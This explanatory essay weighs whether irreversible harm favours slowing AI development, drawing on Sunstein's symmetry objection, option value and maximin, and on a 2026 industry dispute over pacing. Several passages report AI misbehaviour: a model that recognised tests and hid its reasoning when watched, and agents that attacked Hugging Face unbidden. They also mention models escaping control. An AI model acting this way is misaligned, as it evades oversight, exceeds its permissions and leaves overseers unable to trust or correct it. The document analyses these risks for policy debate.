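# Whether irreversibility favours slowing AI development or cuts both ways

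## What is the argument that irreversible harm calls for slower AI development?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each generation can do more without human help than the one before. Many researchers, and some of these companies' leaders, think a sufficiently capable system could do damage from which the world would never recover, either by escaping human control or by helping someone build a biological weapon. The worst case is usually called existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The argument is that people could not try again after such a catastrophe, as they can after most mistakes, so developers should move more slowly than they otherwise would.

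The argument depends on the idea of an irreversible loss, after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or the choices it offered, on the relevant timescale without unacceptable sacrifice. But slower development may also cause irreversible losses.

### The case for caution, premise by premise

People usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

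1. A catastrophe caused by AI could be permanent.
2. Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is.
3. Waiting would tell us more.
4. Those who decide to wait can change their minds later.
5. So waiting deserves extra weight.

A disaster can be very large without being irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could repair most of that damage, whereas extinction, or a loss of control that humans never reverse, would be permanent. Much of the public case for caution does not depend on either. *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, calls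 a slowdown rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It adds that a takeover of large parts of the internet would be bad enough without any fear of extinction. That argument is reasonable, but an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits could support it without any appeal to irreversibility.

The same column does show why permanence would matter. The writer imagines that the fears may prove exaggerated, or that a survivable disaster may shock governments into acting. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, led Britain to regulate medicines in the 1960s, and societies have often learned about dangerous technologies from such disasters. In the column's last scenario, the disaster is catastrophic and it is too late for anyone to act on the lesson.

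There is little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, even for models that already exist. Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the safety tests of Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Testers found that Astra could recognise a test around half the time, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

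Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. If he is right, delay can give people time to improve the odds as well as to learn what they are.

Amodei's own case for taking more time relies on the second use. In the September essay he concedes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little about the dangers by studying them. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions) could greatly reduce the risk. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,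 Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the work needs many years. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a system far more capable than people. Both men accept that time helps but disagree about how much is needed, and a short delay looks much less useful if Lifland is right.

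The remaining premise is that a decision to wait, unlike an extinction, can be reversed. For example, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with safety progress by January. Anthropic can also start training again whenever it chooses.

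The word "extra" in the conclusion matters because a cost-benefit analysis already counts a catastrophe in proportion to its size and likelihood. The argument gives additional weight to the course of action that keeps a choice open until people know more. Economists call this additional weight option value. The premises don't determine how large it is, so someone could accept all of them and still conclude that it justifies a delay of only three weeks.

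### The symmetry objection

The symmetry objection holds that irreversibility favours neither speed nor caution, because both cause permanent losses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stated it in general form for environmental policy. Critics of an AI slowdown can point to three permanent losses from delay. People will die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. A pause meant to be temporary may become a stuck pause, which is lifted only after a very long time or never. And careful developers who hold back may permanently lose their lead to less careful ones. Those who still favour caution need the asymmetry claim, which holds that the permanent losses risked by haste matter more, or are harder to correct, than those caused by delay.

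All three examples put pressure on the premise that those who wait can change their minds, though in different ways.

The premise that waiting is reversible is ambiguous. A government can reverse a decision to wait, but it cannot reverse the deaths that occurred in the meantime. Amodei, who favours slowing down, takes this problem seriously. He thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument for caution needs both the decision and its consequences to be reversible, but this may be true only of the decision.

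Lasting stagnation would contradict the premise that a decision to slow AI development can be revised later. Some people suspect that such stagnation is the aim. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, quotes Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Centre, a conservative-leaning think tank, on an alleged political push to "regulate AI into oblivion", a view that the article calls extreme and unproven. Evidence that pauses last has to come from actual pauses, including those of 2026, rather than from suspicions of this kind.

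A developer that loses its lead by pausing can't fully reverse the decision, because it resumes from a worse position. Rodriguez explains why that position could worsen quickly. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, that competitor might make several months' progress in that time. The example also weakens the premise about learning, since a developer may discover a lot while waiting and then find that somebody else is building the systems to which the discovery applies. However, it applies mainly to developers who wait alone, because nobody gains time on the others if every serious competitor waits.

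None of this disputes that a catastrophe could be permanent or that its probability is unknown. An opponent of slowing down can grant both.

### Which decision is at issue?

"Slowing AI" covers several decisions, and the argument does not apply to them equally.

One decision is whether to train a stronger model. Rodriguez notes that hackers could steal a finished model before its public release, and that a capable enough model might try to escape. Until a model is stolen or escapes, its developer can still delete it.

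Deployment means putting a model to use, whether through public release or internally, where a company's own staff and software agents work with a model that outsiders cannot reach. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access later, so deployment is one of the easier steps to reverse, at least for the model itself. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little to reassure someone mainly worried about theft or accidents inside the laboratory. Conversely, companies could stop building stronger models without withdrawing the ones already in service. Rodriguez points out that people could go on using today's chatbots, and that businesses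 and scientists are far from exhausting what those systems can do.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a developer releases them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Companies already use AI to write code for training new models. Lifland quotes Amodei's description of the most extreme case, in which models build the next model, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it. He favours a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

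The last decision is whether to build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable such a system becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* (2026) reports that President Trump has urged people to use "superintelligence" as the name for AI in general, so his claim that the United States leads the world in superintelligence does not mean that anyone has built AI that far exceeds human ability.

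A person can consistently want fast deployment of present models and a complete halt to self-improving ones. Much of the debate over whether irreversibility favours caution is confused because one side is thinking about whether to deploy present models and the other about whether to halt self-improving ones.

### Pause, slowdown and moratorium

A pause is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above some level that is intended to be temporary. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without halting it. A moratorium is usually a pause backed by formal authority, such as a law or treaty, though many writers use "pause" and "moratorium" interchangeably. For example, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

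A pause can also depend on a trigger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause each time a model fails. Rodriguez calls such rules safety checkpoints and likes their logic, since the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. But she worries that they are no better than the tests they rely on. She describes an alternative, a speed limit, such as a ceiling on the computing power a company may use to train a single model, which regulators would raise gradually. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous model, but it becomes less effective as engineers find ways to get more from the same chips.

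Whether a policy is called a pause or a slowdown is a poor guide to how much delay it produces. Anthropic's six-week wait pauses one activity at one company, while its other research continues. Lifland reports a model in which this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The 60-to-90-day waiting period never stops training, but in the same modelling it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the waiting period applies from January 2027 to every incremental improvement, but the gap between the two policies is wide even so.

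### The dispute over pacing since September 2026

Amodei's September essay turned this into a public argument among the people who build AI. He said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He stated explicitly that pacing development does not mean halting it.

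Rival executives backed him within days. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well, Musk endorsed the call, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. The Financial Times column lists suspicions about this support, including that the companies want a cosy cartel or relief from a ruinously expensive race. MyJoyOnline quotes Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, as saying that nobody had given a substantive account of what "slowdown" means.

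Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said that weekend. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports that on the Monday he claimed all the country needed was a smart president. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces his refusal to the contest with China and describes a Congress too divided to act. Trump's objection is that slowing down would lose the United States its lead. China gave him no reason to drop that objection. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

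The short American lead is a difficulty for Amodei too. WPXI reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, but he wants an extra year or two for alignment. That delay would use up the lead unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips lengthened it. Amodei asks for both in his November sequel, where he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the short lead is a reason to pause AI research and development at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, as slowly as the competition allowed.

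The White House has acted on AI oversight but has not moved to slow development. At the end of September Trump and the leading companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he called morally binding. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a later meeting between the companies and the government, says he still maintains that nobody can slow AI development. At that meeting the companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. The independent committee that will judge their compliance with the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

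## If time never runs backwards, is every choice irreversible?

One reply to the case for caution is that every choice is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time is linear, so every loss is permanent in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Jones never gets the afternoon back. If a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, nothing else will happen on that land in May, even if somebody tears the road up later. Delay is irreversible in the same sense. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, nobody can go back and use the oil in those five years.

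The same reasoning applies to AI. A company that trains a model in January can't undo having trained it then, and a company that waits until March can't get January back. If this is all "irreversible" means, haste and delay are equally irreversible, and irreversibility gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Acts, dates and descriptions

Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it, though he does not conclude that the word is useless. Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. A demolition crew can remove a highway, but nobody can undo the highway's use of that strip of land in May. Similarly, a couple who divorce after three years will always have been married for those three years.

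The passage of time makes every choice irreversible only if the date counts as part of what must be restored. People who fear irreversible harm seldom care about the date. They care whether there is a forest on the hill, and a forest can grow back. Physicists also have reason to distinguish irreversibility from the passage of time. Uffink, in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law*, distinguishes several meanings of "irreversibility" and notes that people still debate whether the second law of thermodynamics can explain the difference between past and future. An ideal pendulum with no friction returns to its exact starting state, so the process is reversible even though time has passed.

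A tougher version of the objection comes from physics. Max Planck argued that the second law of thermodynamics expresses the irreversibility of all natural processes. Friction in a real pendulum turns motion into heat, and nobody can put the pendulum and its surroundings back exactly as they were. This version doesn't depend on dates, so it needs a different answer. Restoration rarely has to be exact. If a forest grows back with the same trees and animals, few people will mind that the molecules are different.

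Philosophers have tried to say what "irreversible" should mean instead. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense, and asks whether each only describes a change or partly judges it. For example, a doctor who calls brain damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore the lost function, and usually implies that the patient is worse off. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, defends the concept against the charge that it is empty. He gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses: an uncertain future makes it prudent to keep options open, people care about preserving some goods beyond their own lifetimes, and the living may owe it to later generations to avoid such losses.

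Many permanent losses hardly matter. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which does not grow back but which nobody thinks deserves special protection. In the talk *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) compared the Great Barrier Reef with a local pond. Filling in the pond might be just as irreversible as losing the reef, yet people worry much less about it. On this view, Sunstein says, irreversibility amplifies a harm, so the change must first be for the worse and large enough to matter.

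Sometimes permanence is the aim. Governments that negotiate nuclear disarmament may want a state to give up its weapons in a way that it cannot easily undo. *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* says irreversibility remains one of the least-studied concepts in that field. Sunstein makes the related point that people will choose to give up flexibility when they expect to misuse it, as Ulysses did when he gave up his freedom of movement before he heard the Sirens.

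### Four definitions and a published model

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 environmental research papers that made substantive use of irreversibility or its opposite, and 74.7 per cent of them gave no definition. At least four definitions are available, and whether a developer acts irreversibly by publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, depends on which definition is used.

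A change is irreversible if nobody can bring back the earlier state, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether an attempted repair was enough. A widely downloaded model fits this definition well, unlike one that has never left its owner's computers. The developer could ask everyone to delete their copies but could never confirm that they all had.

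Restoration is a matter of degree, and Sunstein suggests asking how difficult or expensive it would be rather than whether it is possible. Suppose a developer uploads a model's weights by mistake and takes them down ten minutes later, after three downloads by people it can identify. It might well get those copies back, but it would have no chance after a week and a million downloads. People's reluctance can also make a decision harder to reverse. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, about a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down projects once they are built. The same instinct could keep people from shutting down a model that thousands of businesses rely on, even if its owner could technically switch it off at once.

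The answer also depends on the timescale. Buhr and colleagues distinguish categorical irreversibility, where no reversal is possible, from relative irreversibility, where a change is permanent only over a chosen period. Two influential climate studies in their review use a "political time horizon" of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. For AI the relevant period could be much shorter. Copies of a published model may last indefinitely, but if defences improve, the danger could fade within a few years. So, in line with Sunstein's point about description, publishing the model may be irreversible if described as spreading copies, but reversible if described as creating a danger.

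Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, counts a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the choices available later. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A government that spares the forest can still build the road later, but it can't get the old forest back once it has built the road. Playing tennis is not irreversible in this sense, because tomorrow Jones can still do nearly everything that was possible before. Henry also proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. This result is part of the formal theory of option value.

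To apply Henry's definition to the published model, we have to decide whose choices count. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or correct every copy, and a government loses much of its power to restrict it. But researchers and small firms gain choices, because they can study the model, alter it and run it without permission. Someone who simply counted options might find that publication had increased their number.

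The Paris case suggests that asking whether one can get from each outcome to the other works better than counting. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can usually publish them next year, but it can't make them private again once they are published. Keeping them private may rule out other things in the meantime, such as research that outsiders would have done with the model, but it leaves the decision about publication open.

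Economists who study investment call an expense irreversible when it is a sunk cost, meaning that nobody can recover the money. Sunstein's examples are advertising and office equipment that resells for much less than it cost. He contrasts them with bonds, which a buyer can sell again. For an AI model, the irreversible expense is training. The developer has spent that money whether it then publishes the weights, sells access or deletes everything. Publishing the weights costs very little extra, so the definition, read narrowly, would hardly count publication as irreversible, which is the wrong answer for anyone worried about what strangers will do with the model.

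The definition becomes more useful if it includes the value of waiting. An investor who commits money gives up the chance to learn something first, and so does a developer that publishes. Precautions can have sunk costs too, because a company that pauses training can't recover the rent it paid for idle chips.

A loss can also count as irreversible because the thing lost was unique and nothing else makes up for it. Sunstein's example is a wild river that people value for its origins and history, which an artificial watercourse couldn't replace. Publishing a model doesn't destroy anything of this kind, though deleting the only copy would come closer. But publishing it could lead to harms that do fit the definition. If someone used the model to help make a pathogen and people died, no payment would make up for their deaths.

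The most workable way to judge whether a choice is irreversible is to ask both whether the earlier state can be restored and which later choices remain open. People can still disagree about which sacrifices are acceptable and which period matters, but this test distinguishes a model with a million copies in circulation from one that its owner can switch off, which the argument from time can't do.

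### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

Sunstein's own solution is to allow more than one meaning of irreversibility. He thinks people who emphasise irreversible harm usually have one of two ideas in mind.

One conception of irreversibility is lost flexibility, the concern behind option value, which he takes from environmental economics. He uses the term "irreversibility premium" for the extra amount regulators spend to keep their options open, and he thinks this conception fits climate change best. Cutting emissions early may cost more than waiting, but it gives later governments more room to respond if warming turns out to be severe.

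The other idea, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. When a species of tiger dies out, people don't regard the loss as equivalent to a sum of money, or think a new beach makes up for it. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that their value can't all be measured on a single scale. Sunstein says this doesn't make them infinitely valuable, since people make trade-offs about such things all the time and will pay only so much to protect an endangered species. So people can use this conception to think about a loss, but not to decide how much precaution to take. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends both conceptions to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics.

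A change can be irreversible under one of the two conceptions but not the other. Publishing a model may sharply reduce a government's flexibility without destroying anything irreplaceable. A single death takes somebody irreplaceable but usually leaves society's later choices almost unchanged. Human extinction would be both kinds of loss, which is one reason to treat it separately.

This matters for the dispute over AI because the case for slowing down relies on the flexibility to wait, learn, and then choose. Irreplaceable loss does not favour slowness in the same way, because someone who dies waiting for a cure that came too late is as irreplaceable as someone who dies in an AI accident. A defender of caution who switches between the two ideas mid-argument may make waiting look better than either idea alone supports.

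### Would the same rule have delayed the industrial revolution?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, has used a version of the argument from time against delaying AI. He was replying to someone who claimed that the changes from AI would very likely be irreversible, and that more time to study AI could keep the world from getting stuck with a mediocre future. That person thought raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 per cent mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner.

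Barnett replied that all actions are in a sense irreversible, though large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones. He suggested that the argument therefore amounts to a general rule of delaying large changes to preserve option value. He thought such a rule would have called for pausing all sorts of social, material and moral progress in the past, including the industrial revolution.

Industrialisation is a good counterexample to the view that size and permanence are enough to justify delay. It was enormous, and nobody could have restored the earlier world without unacceptable losses, yet few people now wish it had started later. The person he was answering replied that this is easy to see in hindsight, and that caution might still have been right at the time. That is fair, but it doesn't justify delaying a change only because it is large and permanent.

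However, Barnett's general rule leaves out part of the argument he was answering, which is that people can use the extra time to learn. His opponent doubted that people could have used what they might have learned by delaying the industrial revolution, but said delay might have been right if they could have. An official in 1770 who wanted to know what steam power would do to cities would have had little to study until factories spread, whereas AI researchers have models to examine. Whether they can learn enough from these models to justify a delay is an empirical question that the industrial revolution doesn't settle.

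Size is also only a rough guide to reversibility. In 2020 governments closed schools across much of the world and later reopened them, although the pupils never got the missed months back. Filling in Spiekermann's pond is a tiny change by comparison, but it may be permanent. Barnett claims only a tendency, so such cases don't refute him, but they mean that a rule against irreversible changes would differ from a rule against large ones.

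If every choice is irreversible because time never runs backwards, the simple case for caution fails, since calling a loss irreversible is not enough reason to avoid it. This does not show that haste and delay close off equally many options. A developer that waits two months before publishing a model never gets those months back, but it can normally still publish. If it publishes at once, it can no longer withhold the model for as long as copies survive. Which loss is worse depends on what the model can do and who needed it during those two months.

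## Why did Cass Sunstein say that irreversible losses lie on all sides?

Sunstein reached the symmetry objection through environmental law, without needing the argument from linear time. Environmental treaties and statutes often call for governments to take extra care with harms that they cannot undo. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) accepts that extra care is sensible, but points out that irreversible harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation may itself cause them.

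### A principle that forbids every choice

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved them. In its weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration uses this version, but only for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein largely accepts the weak version. He objects to the strong version, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so regulators must take precautions whenever they cannot rule out serious harm.

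Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions. Suppose a government bans nuclear power because it cannot rule out a meltdown. Electricity companies may then burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The government cannot rule out serious harm from that either, so the principle also forbids the ban. Sunstein therefore complains that the principle gives no guidance, while some other critics think it too timid.

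Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, quotes Sunstein's explanation for why so many people find the precautionary principle helpful. Sunstein says it often seems to give guidance because people neglect probabilities, focusing on one frightening possibility and overlooking the risks of avoiding it. Farber notes that defenders of precaution reply that people handle probabilities badly anyway, and that the principle may correct for this. People could misjudge the risks of AI in either direction. A machine takeover is easier to picture than deaths from a disease that researchers could have cured ten years earlier, but people also tend to dismiss disasters that have never happened.

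The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks a carefully stated precautionary principle escapes Sunstein's charge. He says any version of the principle must specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence for it there must be, and what remedy follows. He also requires consistency, meaning that a government may adopt a precaution only if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, does not also forbid that precaution. For example, if a bare possibility of disaster is enough evidence, the principle rules out coal and every replacement for it. If the standard is a credible scientific account of the disaster, the principle may rule out coal but allow wind farms. Where several precautions pass, Steel prefers the cheapest.

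This saves the principle from contradicting itself, but only where the precaution is clearly less dangerous than the thing it prevents. Defending an AI pause this way would require a standard of evidence that is met by the risk of an AI catastrophe, but not by the risk that a pause becomes hard to end or that less careful developers take the lead.

### Irreversible losses in climate policy

Sunstein argues that even if the precautionary principle covers only irreversible harms, and so leaves out the many that people can repair, there are still irreversible losses on all sides. His main example is climate change. Warming may be irreversible, but so is the spending on cutting emissions. If a country replaces its power stations and later learns that warming will be mild, it cannot get the money back. Replacing coal may also mean more nuclear power, which carries a risk of lasting harm. He therefore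 speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

The nuclear example is the stronger of the two. Wasted money is irreversible in the investor's sense, but a rich country can make up for it from later income, whereas it can seldom do so for land contaminated by an accident.

Sunstein's argument led him to disagree with Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar who wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner treated early emissions cuts as buying an option to stop or slow warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein uses the same kind of reasoning, but he thinks Posner applied it to only one side. A government that spends heavily now also gives up the option of keeping the money until it knows how bad warming will be.

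Sunstein drew support from a paper on the timing of climate policy that the economist Anthony Fisher wrote for a workshop in October 2001. Fisher found that theory alone does not determine whether to act sooner or later. The permanence of warming favours cutting emissions early, while the permanence of investment in new equipment favours waiting for better information. Which is stronger depends on facts such as how long the gases stay in the air, how long the equipment lasts and how soon scientists will know more.

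The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (2002), which hosted the workshop, described unnecessary investment in cutting emissions as a "lesser risk" than irreversible environmental damage in its policy brief on timing. This is compatible with Fisher's finding because it is a judgement about the size of the two losses, not a result of the theory.

Some of Sunstein's critics make the same point more forcefully. It is the main complaint in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post from the time of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The writer grants that both sides carry real risks if the alternative to offshore drilling is more nuclear plants. But if the alternative is saving energy, the writer sees catastrophic and irreversible harm on one side and no appreciable risk on the other. The writer argues that opponents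 of precaution talk as though the risks were always equal.

Sunstein can accept most of this, since he says only that irreversible harms are *sometimes* on all sides. Saving energy also involves irreversible losses, because nobody gets back the money spent on insulation and new machinery. But the objection is right that the existence of losses on both sides settles very little, since a small sunk cost does not cancel out a ruined coastline.

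People disagree about whether AI has an equivalent of saving energy. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that it does, because some policies would reduce the risks of AI without meaningfully affecting innovation. If they are right, irreversible losses from delay are no reason to reject those policies. A pause is harder to defend in this way because it works by delaying development.

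### The precautions Sunstein defends

Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle is more qualified than people often suggest when they cite him. The Center for Progressive Reform post calls him an outspoken critic of the principle but adds that he once conceded that cost-benefit analysis might not suit decisions involving irreversible losses. Farber also describes him as a critic who recognises that catastrophic risks may be different.

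In the 2006 article, Sunstein proposes two narrower principles to replace the strong precautionary principle. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is. Under this principle, they should accept some expense now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. This is close to Posner's argument, except that regulators must also count any irreversible losses that doing so would cause.

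The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for regulators to take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein gives two reasons for it. One is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths amounts to a million expected deaths, yet many people would treat that chance as close to zero. The other reason is that regulators sometimes have no probabilities to multiply. But the principle has a limit, because eliminating the worst outcome sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

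Sunstein thought there were irreversible losses on both sides of climate policy, but he judged the losses from warming to be worse and concluded that they justify the cost of cutting emissions. He and Posner therefore disagreed about the argument more than about the policy. His support for climate action is relevant when people cite him against slowing AI.

### When nobody knows the odds

Comparing the two sides is harder when nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein argues that this rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

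Sunstein's later work on maximin discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work at length. In *A core precautionary principle*, Gardiner (2006) imagines a choice between two options. With the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks much better.

Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

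1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about the gains they would give up by playing safe.
3. The option they reject could turn out unacceptably badly.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Few decisions meet all these conditions, so his principle avoids the objection that precaution forbids everything. He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met them.

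Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, doubts that the second condition often holds. He says that following maximin on climate change would almost certainly make energy much more expensive and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so people have good reason to care about what they would give up. He also thinks that genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example. That is a reason to be less sure that a new technology meets Gardiner's conditions.

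The article opens under the heading *‘We simply do not know’*, a phrase Sunstein takes from John Maynard Keynes. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. So AI may well meet Gardiner's condition about probabilities, but it clearly fails the one about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also deprive people of extraordinary improvements in wealth, health and safety.

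Sunstein's solution is to drop the requirement that the gains be small, and instead ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes and what people would lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it to avoid the loss, which is absurd if society can easily afford $10 million. The same ban would look much more reasonable if the worst case were extinction.

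Farber's proposal also takes account of both the best case and the worst. He would score each option as

α × (value of the worst case) + (1 − α) × (value of the best case),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker is. If α is 1, only the worst case matters and the rule becomes maximin. Farber notes that when the best case is extremely good, his rule recommends a fairly neutral attitude to uncertainty unless α is very high.

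Two people could therefore agree on the best and worst outcomes of AI and still disagree about policy because one is more pessimistic. But the result also depends on how they value those outcomes. Suppose someone scores the best case as +1, extinction as −1,000 and not building the technology as 0. Under the formula, not building it is the better choice whenever α is above about 0.001, so even an extreme optimist would hold back. If extinction scores only −1, α has to be above 0.5. In this case the argument is mostly about how bad extinction is compared with how good the best outcome is.

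Sunstein concedes that maximin is also limited because regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds and can usually give at least a range. But people may have reason to guard against terrible outcomes even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) presents such risk-avoidance as a better basis for the precautionary principle than an aversion to unknown probabilities.

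Sunstein's conclusion is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown, and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He names AI as an example, and accepts that this approach may lead to too many precautions.

In Sunstein's argument, "wait and learn" refers to regulators putting off action until they have better information. A company that holds back a model to study it is also waiting and learning, but in that case the waiting is the precaution. The value of information can therefore support delaying a model or delaying the rules for it.

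Most of Sunstein's other recent work on AI is about different questions. For example, Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses "Choice Engines", AI tools that could help consumers overcome biases and poor information. People who cite him for or against a pause are mostly applying his general argument themselves.

### Likelihood and magnitude on each side

Sunstein's argument implies that we should compare how likely and how large the irreversible losses are on each side. Both sides of the AI debate would need to offer more than they usually do to make that comparison possible. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the physicist Max Tegmark takes a precautionary position on a proposed moratorium on superintelligence, which would last until there was broad scientific consensus and public support. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, emphasises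 experimentation, competition and the practical obstacles to a ban.

Someone on Tegmark's side has to show how much the moratorium would reduce the probability of extinction, not just that extinction would be permanent or even fairly likely. If the risk were 10 per cent without a moratorium and 9 per cent with one, only the one-percentage-point reduction would count in the moratorium's favour. Supporters also have to estimate how long it would take to reach a scientific consensus, how likely the moratorium would be to never end, and what people would lose in the meantime.

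Someone on Ball's side needs to say how large the permanent losses from delay are and how likely a moratorium is to cause them, not just point out that such losses exist. They also need to estimate the chance that experimentation leads to a mistake that nobody survives to correct.

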